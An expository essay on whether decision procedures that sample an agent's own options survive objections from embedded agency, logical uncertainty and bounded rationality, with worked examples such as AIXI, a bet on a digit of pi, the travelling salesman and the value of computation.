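# Embedded agency and logical uncertainty as objections to decision procedures that sample an agent's own decisions

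## What does it mean for an agent to sample its own decisions?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among several possible actions. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and gets something back from them, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Many models of choice in economics, psychology and computer science describe deliberation as a kind of sampling, in which the agent draws a possible decision, evaluates it, and keeps it or draws again.

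One objection to this picture is that a real agent is part of the world it acts on. It has to run computations to learn facts about its options, those computations take time and may concern the agent itself, and others may predict its decision. The objection has no standard statement, but parts of it appear in research on embedded agency (agents that are part of their own environment), logical uncertainty (not knowing what follows from what one knows) and bounded rationality (choice with limited time, memory and effort). Whether it succeeds depends a good deal on what the sampling models claim.

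### Options, policies and expected utility

An option is an action the agent could choose in a given decision problem, such as taking an umbrella. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each situation, such as taking an umbrella whenever the forecast gives a chance of rain above 30 per cent. An agent can also choose between policies, as in several of the models below.

The standard way to rank options is by expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given that option. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) writes the expected utility of an option x as the sum of Q(y | x) · U(x, y) over every observation y that might follow, where Q gives the probabilities and U the utilities.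 For example, suppose a box holds 60 black balls and 40 white ones, and a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is black and nothing if it is white. If utility is measured in dollars, the bet's expected utility is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.

Choosing then means picking the option with the highest number. The usual shorthand is arg max f(a), the action a at which the function f is largest. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treat most optimisation as a variant of this, in which a function scores each candidate in a space and the task is to find one that scores highly. The shorthand doesn't specify how the agent obtains f.

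### Drawing, evaluating, keeping

A sampling-based decision procedure draws a candidate decision from a probability distribution and evaluates it by finding the value of f for that candidate. It then keeps the candidate, rejects it, or changes the probability of eventually choosing it. The procedure repeats these steps until a stopping rule applies.

Agents sample because there are usually too many possibilities to go through. *Sampling Data, Beliefs, and Actions* (Brockbank, Holdaway and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of deciding what to wear to a party. Ten shirts, eight pairs of trousers and five pairs of shoes make 400 outfits, and how good each one is depends on what sort of party it turns out to be. People think of only a few outfits, imagine a few kinds of party, and wear the outfit that comes out best.

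Exhaustive search is the limiting case, in which the agent draws every candidate exactly once. In the pseudo-code given by Ortega and colleagues, the agent starts with any candidate as the current best, compares it with each of the others in turn, replaces it whenever another does at least as well, and returns the one that remains. Someone who wants the longest of six straws can measure all six, but this is impractical with a million unsorted straws. The other procedures in the family stop the search early.

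The simplest of these is to take the best of n draws, as the party guest does with her outfits. If the draws are independent and every option is equally likely to come up, the chance that at least one draw lands in the best tenth of all options is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is about 65 per cent for ten draws and about 95 per cent for twenty-nine, however many options there are. People seem to manage with fewer draws because the options that come to mind are not a random selection. Brockbank and colleagues report an experiment in which handball players were shown a game situation and, 60 per cent of the time, ended up choosing the first action they had thought of. They also report simulations of an agent with 1,000 possible actions, each of which took time to consider. The best number of actions to consider was below ten as long as the correlation between an action's true worth and its chance of coming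 to mind was above 0.25.

An agent can also do without a fixed n. In the procedure that Ortega and colleagues favour, the agent draws a candidate and immediately accepts or rejects it, using a partly random test that better candidates are more likely to pass. For the heap of straws, this means picking up one straw after another until one is long enough. The straws don't have to be compared with each other, so several people could search the heap at once.

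Some models adjust the probabilities of candidates instead of keeping or rejecting each one. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) describe an agent that starts with its probability spread over many options and deliberates by gradually shifting it from less likely options to more likely ones. On this account, a diner who starts out evenly torn between soup and fish and ends up 80 to 20 in favour of the soup has deliberated, even though she might still order the fish.

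In the last member of the family, the agent estimates an option's value from how that option turned out when the agent took it before. The textbook case is the "bandit" problem, in which a player faces several slot-machine levers with unknown odds and can learn about them only by pulling. Suppose each pull of a lever has a 90 per cent chance of paying one dollar and a 10 per cent chance of paying five, for an average of $1.40. A player who tries it five times has a 59 per cent chance of never seeing the five dollars, and will then estimate the lever's value at one dollar. Brockbank and colleagues note that people in such experiments tend to take very few samples even when samples cost almost nothing, and so miss rare outcomes.

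Experience can also shape which options people think to evaluate. In another study that Brockbank and colleagues describe, people listing meals for someone recovering from dental surgery tended to name their own favourite dishes and were less likely to come up with food that is easy to eat with a sore mouth.

Brockbank and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sampling an action": bringing it to mind to consider it, and doing it to learn from the result. The bandit player samples in the second sense, and every other member of the family so far samples in the first. An example from Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, shows the difference. The agent's first action leads permanently either to heaven, where it gets a reward at every later step, or to hell, where it never gets any. The agent cannot try both and compare, so any evaluation before it chooses has to happen in thought.

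### AIXI

Hutter's paper describes AIXI, an ideal agent that does all its evaluating in thought and considers every possibility. AIXI is the most complete version of the scheme of maximising f(a) that anyone has developed.

In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Hutter models both as Turing machines (idealised computers), one running the agent's policy and the other running the environment. They share two tapes, one for actions and one for observations and rewards. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot read.

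AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It keeps the programs that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far, given the actions taken so far. It weights each program by one half raised to the power of the program's length in bits, so a ten-bit program gets a weight of 1/1024. For every policy that fits its past actions, AIXI calculates the total reward the policy would collect from now until the end under each program, multiplies each total by the program's weight, and adds up the results. It then performs the next action of the policy with the highest sum.

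For example, suppose AIXI has one step left and only two programs fit the past. The first program is ten bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and nothing for the right. The second is twelve bits long and rewards only the right button, with 3. The first program is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight. Multiplying each reward by its program's relative weight gives 4 × 1 = 4 for left and 1 × 3 = 3 for right, so AIXI presses left.

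AIXI thus searches exhaustively over everything the agent might do and every computable world it might be in. Hutter argues that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but he also says that no computer could run it. His cut-down version considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps, but its computation time still grows as t · 2ˡ. When l is 100, 2ˡ alone is more than 10³⁰.

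### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as a foil and illustrate what is odd about it with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can also hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

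Emmy is inside the world she is trying to improve, with no controller or screen. Alexei can poke his universe to see what happens, whereas Emmy, in Demski and Garrabrant's phrase, "is the universe poking itself". She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an accurate copy of it in her mind. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can reason about herself and alter herself, and the world may contain other things very like her. Her decision is one more fact about the environment, and she will take only one action.

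Agents like Alexei are dualistic: they stand outside their environment and touch it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Agents like Emmy are embedded. AIXI belongs with Alexei. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because it takes its own policy to be something that no event in the world can overwrite. (The vocabulary can mislead here. In 2003 Hutter introduced AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", and by that he meant only that it interacts with one.)

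AIXI is separated from its environment by its hypotheses as well as by the private work tapes. Those hypotheses include every computable environment but are limited to environments that a program can at least approximate, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a world containing a second AIXI is not among the first one's hypotheses.

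### Two ways of not knowing

Alexei may not know which game he is playing, but once he does, he knows everything else about it, including what each possible sequence of button presses would do. Demski and Garrabrant describe his uncertainty as only ever empirical, never logical.

Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about which world one is in. For example, one might not know whether a coin hidden under a cup landed heads or tails. Lifting the cup resolves the uncertainty, and Bayes' theorem is a well-understood rule for how beliefs should change given this kind of evidence.

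Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows or believes. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7. Someone who knows how pi is defined, and has noticed that its digits tend to come up equally often, should give the claim a probability of roughly 10 per cent. Yet the definition of pi already determines the digit, and the only way to find out what it is would be a calculation far too long for anyone to carry out.

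Ordinary probability theory does not allow for the 10 per cent, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every logical falsehood a probability of 0. This idealisation, called logical omniscience, assumes that a reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from their beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016) points out that people reasoning about practical matters are usually unsure both how the world is and what that implies.

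A sampling agent may not know the value f(a) of a candidate because it lacks information about the world, or because it has all the information but has not yet calculated f(a).

### What it takes to sample freely

Alexei can consider any sequence of button presses, see at once what it would lead to, and rely on getting that result if he carries it out. An agent in this position can sample its decisions freely, where "freely" combines three separate assumptions. The literature does not divide them this way, and the division and names serve only to organize the discussion here.

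The no-cost assumption is that the agent can learn the value of a sampled option with negligible computation. The any-option assumption is that the agent can coherently consider every option, regardless of which one it will choose. The same-result assumption is that a sampled decision shows what would happen if the agent actually chose that option.

Each of them could fail in ordinary circumstances. For example, a guest at a friend's party might be deciding whether to leave at ten, at midnight or at two.

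To find out what leaving at ten is worth, she has to work out whether the ten o'clock bus meets the last train, and how much sleep she would get compared with taking a taxi at midnight. All the timetables are on her phone, so she only has to do the calculation. But that takes several minutes, and if she starts at five to ten, the bus may be gone before she finishes. The no-cost assumption would then fail. Ortega and colleagues explicitly adopt a mild form of the assumption "for simplicity", in which evaluating a candidate takes a constant number of computation steps. Evaluation still takes computation, but the amount gives no reason to evaluate one candidate rather than another, since it is the same for all of them. Other models in the family are stricter. Gottwald and Braun list samples and forward simulations among the resources that a decision can use up.

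Now suppose the guest knows that she always leaves by ten. When she considers staying until two, she may imagine something that would keep her there, such as a missed bus or a sick friend. Staying late then looks dreadful for reasons that have nothing to do with the party. And if she is certain that she will leave by ten, she can't get an answer from the usual mathematics, because the standard definition of conditional probability applies only when the condition has a probability above zero. In this case, the any-option assumption would fail.

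Or suppose that she once stayed until two because a coin came up heads, and her hosts were delighted. She concludes that staying until two is an excellent option and makes a habit of it. Her hosts come to expect it, so they put the good wine away at midnight and after a while invite her less often. She correctly learned from the coin toss what happens when she stays late unexpectedly, but she needed to know what happens when she is someone who stays late. In this case the same-result assumption would fail. The assumption is easy to overlook because the notation doesn't show it. In Brockbank and colleagues' formula, an option's score depends on the action and the state of the world, and the probabilities of the states depend only on the data the agent has seen. No term represents how the agent came to pick the action, or who expected that choice.

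One assumption can fail while the others hold. Measuring a million straws takes far too long, so the no-cost assumption is false for the heap. But a straw's length doesn't depend on who picks it up or why, and the chooser can still measure a straw no matter how sure she is that she won't pick it.

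## Why must a real agent compute to learn about its own options?

The party guest had every timetable on her phone and still did not know when to leave. Many decisions are like hers, and the central argument against free sampling starts from them:

1. What an option is worth to an agent often follows from facts the agent already has.
2. To derive that worth, the agent has to carry out computation steps.
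3. Those steps use time and machinery that belong to the world the agent is acting on.
4. So the agent does not start with a finished table of values from which to sample. It has to fill in the entries it wants, and the world changes while it does so.

No single author gives the argument in this form, but several support its premises. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the starting state of its world, yet can infer what follows only very approximately. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, attributes logical uncertainty, which he calls "deductive uncertainty", to people's limited ability to reason. The first premise includes the word "often" because many options are uncertain only because the agent lacks information about the world, as when someone holding an umbrella can't work out by thinking alone whether it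 will rain.

Even ordinary learning depends on this kind of work. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone who has not worked out the consequences of a belief can't tell how much the evidence supports or undermines it.

The second premise holds even though a correct answer can turn up without any calculation. A program that always prints "1" is right about every question whose answer is 1. MacFie concludes that it makes no sense to assess uncertainty about one mathematical question in isolation, because the best output is the true answer, and a program can have that answer written into it. A method that does well across a whole class of questions needs computation. An agent facing a single question still needs such a method, because it can't tell which program has the right answer without first working out the answer.

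The third premise distinguishes Emmy from Alexei. In Hutter's model, the environment waits for the agent's next action, so AIXI could calculate for a million years between two actions without missing anything. Emmy's world keeps changing while she calculates. An agent outside its world would also start without a table of values if its computing power were limited, so the first two premises support much of the conclusion by themselves. But when the agent is inside its world, filling in one entry can alter or remove another, as when the guest misses the bus because she is still calculating.

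### A bet on a digit of pi

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a decision problem with two options. The first pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is either 0 or 1. The second pays 0.6 for certain. The agent knows all of this and the definition of pi.

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, the only advice Bayesian decision theory offers here is to calculate the digit, then take the first option if it is 1 and the second if it is 0. They add that the calculation is probably intractable. As far as they know, nobody has established whether one can guess the n-th digit better than chance in fewer than roughly n steps. If one can't, the calculation takes about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Even if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe performed a billion steps a second, it would take about 3,000 years to settle a bet that pays at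 most 1.

Most people would take the 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues share the intuition that this is the rational choice, provided that nobody with limited computing power can predict such digits better than chance. The obvious justification is that the first option is worth 0.5 on average. But a theory that assumes logical omniscience can't give it that value, because it treats the digit as already known. Oesterheld and colleagues offer a theory that can, based on how an agent learns over a long series of bets.

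The example is much older than research on embedded agency. Oesterheld and colleagues cite an early use by the statistician Leonard Jimmie Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived probabilities and utilities from rules of consistent preference. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), Savage listed the problems with his theory that still puzzled him. One was that the theory requires you to act "in accordance with the logical implications of all that you know", so if you had to bet on a remote digit of pi, you could comply fully only by computing the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage thought some departures from the theory were inevitable and some were "even laudable". He asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but couldn't prove, that this would lead to paradox.

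The problem extends beyond pi. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who replied to Savage in the same year, called it "entirely general", since it concerns logical consequence as such. Oesterheld and colleagues give more ordinary cases, including planning in two-player games and judging whether a cryptographic method is safe.

### A tour of twenty cities

Another of their examples is the travelling salesman problem, in which someone wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities and has a table of all the distances between them. With 20 cities and a fixed starting city, the other 19 can come in 19! orders. That counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are 19!/2 different tours, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need nearly two years to check them all.

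A better method builds the best tour from the best partial routes, which takes roughly n² · 2ⁿ steps for n cities. For 20 cities, that is about 400 million steps, which take less than a second on the same machine. For 60 cities, it takes more than 130,000 years. Cleverer programs solve many larger problems exactly, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every arrangement of cities. All of these methods start with a complete table of distances and derive the answer from it.

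Sampling works well here. To score a tour, the agent looks up 20 distances and adds them, so scoring 1,000 random tours takes about 20,000 additions. The shortest of the 1,000 is almost certain to be among the best 1 per cent of all tours, though that group contains some 6 × 10¹⁴ tours. An agent that drew a million tours would have a decent route within a second, but only about one chance in 60 billion of hitting the very best.

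Savage gave a similar example, which he thought showed the impracticality of his theory better than his example about pi did. Someone has to compose a ten-word telegram. The number of possible messages is finite, and the writer can dismiss most of them at once as gibberish. But a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ sequences, and after the writer has done her best, a friend may suggest a message that had never occurred to her but that she immediately recognizes as better. Her difficulty was finding the message, and another draw, from her own head or a friend's, might have helped.

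The ideal theory gives no reason to draw at random. Savage remarked that the random samples statisticians rely on are incompatible with his theory, at least for a single decision-maker. He attributed their value largely to people's vagueness about their own preferences and their intellectual inability to comply with the theory. His remark was about collecting data, but the same reasoning applies to drawing candidate decisions. An agent that already knew the length of every tour would simply choose the shortest, so the tour-sampler has a use for sampling only because it is not an ideal agent.

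### What a draw can tell the agent

An agent might try to use sampling to decide the pi bet too. It would draw a 1 or a 0 many times, according to how likely it thinks each digit is, and average the payoffs. If it thinks the two are equally likely, 1,000 draws will give an average close to 0.5, and it will take the sure 0.6. If it gives the digit a 70 per cent chance of being 1, the average will be close to 0.7, and it will take the other option. Because the draws come from the agent's own probabilities, the average only approximates the probability it started with and gives it no information about the actual digit.

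Fewer draws make matters worse. An agent that thinks 0 and 1 equally likely and makes three draws will get at least two 1s half the time. Its average is then above 0.6, so it chooses the option it would rate lower if it consulted its belief directly. With five draws, this happens about 19% of the time (6 cases in 32).

By contrast, the agent learns something when it draws a tour at random, because it calculates the tour's length from the real distances. Drawing candidates is therefore informative when scoring each one takes little computation and the difficulty is that there are so many. In the pi bet, the agent has time to list both options, and the only difficulty is scoring one of them.

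An agent could instead sample something related to the digit but easier to calculate, such as a few thousand earlier binary digits of pi. If about half are 1s, it might take this as support for its 50 per cent estimate. These draws do yield information, because the agent calculates each digit from the definition. But they only show how often digits of pi tend to be 1, so the agent still has to judge that the remote digit is like the others. This fits MacFie's view that uncertainty about mathematics has to concern a class of questions.

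### An ideal to measure against

The usual reply to the central argument is that the ideal theory sets a standard for good decisions and was never intended as a procedure. On this view, a standard isn't refuted just because nobody can meet it, and people can still aim for it, as carpenters aim for a perfectly straight line.

Demski and Garrabrant give this reply to a computer science theorist arguing with a programmer. The programmer complains that nobody would run the theorist's abstract model because it would take far too long. The theorist answers that the model is meant to help people understand something that also matters for programs they would run, not to be run itself. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist. Their objection to AIXI is not that it is too slow, and they don't require the answers to their own puzzles to run on a computer.

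For the twenty cities, the theorist seems to be right. "The shortest tour" has a clear meaning even if nobody ever finds it, so we can say that a method which usually comes within 2 per cent of the shortest tour is better than one that comes within 10 per cent. It also explains why it is reasonable to keep searching, since each new draw either improves on the best tour so far or leaves it unchanged.

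It is harder to see how an agent could approximate the ideal in the pi bet. Someone who takes the 0.6 has done either what an omniscient agent would do or the opposite, and she can't find out which. If the digits are as unpredictable as they look, a person who stops halfway through the calculation may know no more about the digit than a person who never began. The standard also ranks people oddly. If the digit is 1, a gambler who took the first option on a whim ranks above someone who thought carefully and took the 0.6, because only the gambler chose as an omniscient agent would.

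Savage knew about the difficulty. A contradiction makes a mathematical theory worthless, but he hoped that a theory of how to decide could be slightly wrong and still useful. He conceded that an almost valid theory usually has some consequences that are "catastrophically false", and he asked whether philosophy could explain how to live with such theories.

He also described a more modest use for the ideal. A person can use it to "police his own potential decisions for incoherency", that is, to check whether the decisions he is inclined to make fit together. This works even for the pi bet. Suppose someone is willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 1, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is 0. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whichever digit it is. She can see that one of her prices has to come down without knowing the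 digit. Savage's theory doesn't determine which, and he did not think anyone should expect it to.

That benefit survives the central argument. The full theory, however, sets a stricter standard. If she lowers both prices to 50 cents, they fit together as far as she can tell, but a logically omniscient agent would pay a dollar for one ticket and nothing for the other. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who has worked out more of the consequences can exploit someone who hasn't. A bookmaker who knew the digit could sell her the losing ticket for a sure profit. By the theory's standard, both the 60-cent and the 50-cent prices are mistaken, though she could have noticed the problem only with the 60-cent ones.

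### What a bettor ought to do

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz examines the sense of "ought" in which what people ought to do depends only on their own perspective. He observes that this "ought" seems to imply "can". If Jones is lost in the woods and his map is on a phone with a dead battery, it would be absurd to insist that he ought to consult it. For Schwarz, the relevant kind of "can" requires all the preconditions of the act to be in place, both inside the agent and outside. The bettor has no machine that could calculate the digit, so by this test it isn't true that she ought to calculate it and then choose.

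A defender of the ideal might answer that the agent doesn't need to calculate anything. She only has to take the option that pays more, and she can take either one by reaching for it.

A case that Schwarz takes from Frank Jackson shows what is wrong with this answer. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve the symptoms without curing him. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him and the other would kill him, and Jill can't find out which is which. She ought to give drug A. Curing the patient would have the best outcome, but "cure the patient" doesn't properly describe an option for her, because she doesn't know which drug would do that. Schwarz concludes that a description of an option must not draw on facts outside the agent's evidence. "Take the option that pays more" seems to be bad advice for the same reason.

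Jill, however, lacks evidence, whereas the bettor has the definition of pi, from which the digit follows. If a person's evidence includes everything that follows from it, the bettor's evidence settles which option pays more, and she has no excuse for missing it. If it includes only what she has the means to work out, she is in Jill's position. The principle that "ought" implies "can" therefore shifts the dispute to what counts as having evidence, which again raises the issue of logical omniscience.

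Hacking preferred an account closer to what people can do. 園 (2001), in *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について*, a Japanese commentary on Savage's paper, explains that Hacking started from an examiner's view of knowledge. A student may know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the conclusion, yet not know q because she never thought to put these together. Hacking then called a statement "personally possible" for someone if she doesn't know it to be false. On this account, both values of the remote digit are possible for the bettor, and she may give each a probability. According to 園, Savage criticised an early draft of the essay line by line. 園 is unsure how far such reflections help with the foundations of statistics.

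Hacking's account is more lenient toward the bettor, perhaps too lenient. Someone who bets on whether 17 × 23 is 391 without checking also doesn't know the answer, but most people would think she should have spent ten seconds working it out. The account allows for what people have not worked out, but it does not yet distinguish what they should have worked out from what they could reasonably leave alone.

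MacFie draws the line by setting a limit on computing resources and asking which method within it assigns the best degrees of belief, averaged over the questions that tend to come up. A method that couldn't do the multiplication would score badly, because better methods are available within any sensible limit. If no method within the limit beats chance on remote digits of pi, none does better than saying 50 per cent, so the bettor is right to take the 0.6. MacFie notes that without a limit the problem disappears, and the best method is the one that is always correct.

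This seems to be the right verdict on both bets. But reaching it requires somebody to compare all the feasible methods, which can be harder than answering the original question. MacFie no longer needs the agent to be logically omniscient, but he still assumes that the person who builds the model and judges the agent is, and so can always make this comparison. He admits that this assumption is false, and accepts it because a model that included the modeller's own uncertainty would face a regress.

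### When there is no ideal agent

Logical omniscience is out of reach in the tour and pi bet examples, but one can still describe, without contradiction, an agent that knows the length of every tour and every digit of pi. Demski and Garrabrant's main complaint concerns cases where logical omniscience would be contradictory. They accept that AIXI helps explain one aspect of realistic agents, their roughly following Bayes' theorem over a set of roughly adequate hypotheses. But they argue that embedded agents also have to solve problems that are "different in kind".

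One of their illustrations is a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will look at the map and then build the road to prove it wrong. More skill or time wouldn't help the surveyor, because the builders would make the road differ from any map they were shown.

Oesterheld and colleagues give a decision problem with the same structure, the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses the sure ½, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is logically omniscient, does not randomise, and always takes the option it knows to be worth more. If it knows it will take the sure ½, it also knows the other option is worth 1, so it takes that instead. If it knows it will take the other option, it knows that option is worth 0, so it takes the sure ½. Either way, its belief about its choice is false, which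 contradicts the assumption of omniscience. So no agent, however fast it thinks, can follow standard Bayesian decision theory on this problem.

An actual agent can handle the offer easily. If it takes the second option it gets 0, because its program has then not chosen the first, so it should take the first option and get ½. But it cannot begin with a correct table of what each option is worth and pick the largest number. The reply that the ideal is only a standard therefore fails in this case, because no ideal agent exists for a real one to resemble.

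Oesterheld and colleagues chose the offer for its simplicity, and they call it extreme and unrealistic. But they argue that ordinary interactions between rational agents have the same features, since each agent thinks about what the other will choose and may gain by proving the other wrong. Demski and Garrabrant's example of rock-paper-scissors causes the same problem if both players want to win and can predict each other better than chance.

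## Can the cost of thinking be counted as one more cost of the decision?

Counting the cost of computation can't help with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, because an agent runs into a contradiction there even if computation costs it nothing. In the pi bet and the tour of the cities, however, the only trouble is that computing takes too long. Savage asked whether one could extend his theory to cover the cost of thinking. The obvious way is to treat each piece of thinking as an action with a cost, which the agent should take only if the benefit exceeds the cost.

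The idea is about as old as Savage's question. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces it to two papers from 1968. Matheson noted in one that choosing what to compute is itself a decision problem, and I. J. Good proposed in the other using the idea to control a chess program's search. Good later called it "Type II rationality" when an agent solves this problem optimally before acting. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald then worked out the theory for whole sequences of computations and tried it on the board game Othello.

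### The value of a computation

The value of a computation is the expected value of the agent's best option after computing, minus the expected value of its best option now, minus the cost of computing. In the pi bet, the agent gives each digit a probability of 0.5, so its best option now is the sure 0.6. If it learned the digit, half the time it would get 1 and the other half it would take the 0.6, for an average of 0.8. Learning the digit is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 before costs. A calculation of 10¹⁰⁰ steps costs more than that unless each step costs less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁰¹, so the agent should take the 0.6 without calculating.

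The same comparison gives a different answer for 17 × 23. Suppose someone can have $60 for certain, or $100 if the product is 391, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. Ten seconds of multiplication are then worth $20 to her, and she ought to do it. Hacking's account allows both bettors to skip their calculations, but if we count the value of a computation, only the bettor whose calculation costs more than it is worth may skip it.

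A computation has value only if it might change the choice. Suppose a short calculation would move the agent's probability that the digit is 1 from 0.5 to either 0.55 or 0.45. The agent would take the 0.6 either way, so the calculation is worth nothing, even though the agent would learn something about pi. If the probability would move to 0.7 or 0.3 instead, the agent would switch half the time, and the calculation would be worth 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.05. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026), a paper on choosing computations, works out exactly when the information a computation provides agrees with its value for the decision.

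### Paying for draws

An agent that draws options at random can apply this test to each draw. The chance that n draws include at least one option from the top fraction q is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For the top 1 per cent, the chance is 50 per cent after 69 draws, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 299, so the two hundred draws after the first hundred add only 32 percentage points.

At some point another draw adds less than it costs. Suppose the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw costs 0.01. The best of n draws is worth n/(n + 1) on average. A ninth draw raises this from 0.889 to 0.9, slightly more than its cost, but a tenth adds only about 0.009. So an agent that fixes the number of draws in advance should take nine, which leaves it with 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81. It can do better by drawing until it finds an option worth at least 0.86 and taking that one. This takes about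 seven draws on average and yields an option worth about 0.93, or 0.86 after subtracting the cost of the draws.

In the partly random test that Ortega and colleagues favour, the agent accepts an option x with probability exp(b(U(x) − Umax)). Here U(x) is the option's utility, Umax is the highest utility of any option, and b measures how much the agent can deliberate. When b is 0, the agent accepts whatever it draws first. As b increases, the agent becomes more likely to reject any option short of the best.

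For example, suppose there are ten equally likely options, one worth 1 and nine worth 0, and b is 3. The best option always passes the test, and a worthless one passes with probability exp(−3), or about 5 per cent. On each draw, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of accepting the best option and a 4.5 per cent chance of accepting a worthless one. It therefore stops on 14.5 per cent of draws, so it takes about seven draws on average and chooses the best option 10/14.5, or 69 per cent, of the time. If b is 5, it chooses the best option 94 per cent of the time and takes about nine draws. These figures depend on the proportion of good options, not their number, so they would be the same for a million options of which 100,000 were worth 1.

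Ortega and colleagues derive this test from a particular way of charging for deliberation. If the agent starts with probabilities Q(x) of choosing each option and ends with probabilities P(x), they score the result as

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/b) Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from where it started, and dividing it by b converts it into a cost in units of utility. In the example, the agent has an expected utility of 0.69 and a deliberation cost of 0.33, which leaves a net utility of 0.36. An agent that picked at random would have no deliberation cost and a net utility of 0.1. One that always chose the best option would have a cost of 0.77 and a net utility of 0.23, so at this value of b a perfectly rational agent does worse than the one in the example.

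But the agent has to know Umax before it looks at the options. If it guesses 2 when the true value is 1, it still makes the same choices but needs about 139 draws instead of seven. If it guesses 0, it accepts its first draw.

### When one sample is enough

An agent can also sample what might happen if it takes an option. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask how many such samples are worth taking. In their example, a driver can reach the airport by a bridge or a tunnel. She imagines a few possible states of the traffic, sampling them according to how likely she thinks they are, and takes the route that is better in most of them. If the route more likely to be better is in fact better with probability p, and her samples lead her to choose it with probability q, she chooses the better route with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

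Suppose p is 0.7. A driver who considered every possibility would always take the likelier route and be right 70 per cent of the time. A driver who imagines one state of the traffic is right 58 per cent of the time, and one who imagines three is right 61 per cent of the time. Vul and colleagues also average over p, treating every value from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely. Then a driver who guesses is right 50 per cent of the time. One sample raises this to 67 per cent, three to 70 and five to 71, but no number of samples would raise it above 75.

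Later samples therefore add little, and they use up time that the agent could spend on other decisions. Suppose acting on a decision takes ten seconds, each sample takes one second, and every right decision earns a dollar. In an hour, an agent that guesses makes 360 decisions and earns about $180. With one sample per decision, it makes 327 decisions and earns about $218. With three, it makes 277 and earns about $194. Vul and colleagues conclude that the agent shouldn't sample at all if a sample takes as long as acting. If each takes one second, the agent can make 100 guesses in 100 seconds and get 50 right, but with one sample per decision it can make only 50 decisions. If a mistake loses as much as a success earns, one sample is best until acting takes about ten times as long as sampling. Vul and colleagues get similar answers for agents that can stop as soon as enough samples agree.

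People seem to decide in something like this way. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues discuss, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best prediction for someone who knew how baking times vary. But individual answers varied about as much as baking times do, as if each person had thought of only one or a few cakes.

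The argument for taking so few samples depends on the agent having a long series of small decisions to make. It doesn't apply to someone deciding whether to have an operation, because she has no series of other decisions to make in the time she saves. Vul and colleagues also assume that the agent can sample from the beliefs it ought to have, given its evidence. This is reasonable for the driver, who has a good sense of the traffic to draw on, but not for the pi bettor, who learns nothing about the real digit by imagining digits.

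### Which simulation to run

A program that plays Go can choose a move by simulating many games that begin with each candidate move. It has to decide which move to simulate next and when to stop. Hay and colleagues call this the metalevel decision, as opposed to the object-level decision of what to play.

Many programs choose which move to simulate next with a rule borrowed from the bandit problem, but Hay and colleagues argue that the rule doesn't fit. Bandit rules steer a gambler away from levers that look bad because pulling a bad one loses real money. A program has less reason to avoid simulating moves that look bad, since a simulated defeat takes no more computation than a simulated victory. Bandit rules also assume that the gambler keeps pulling levers forever, so they don't specify when to stop.

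In Hay and colleagues' model, the agent pays a fixed cost c for each simulation, then receives the value of the option it takes. They prove that the best policy's expected number of simulations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. For example, if the pi bettor could buy evidence about the digit for 0.01 each time, she should expect to buy it at most 0.2/0.01 = 20 times.

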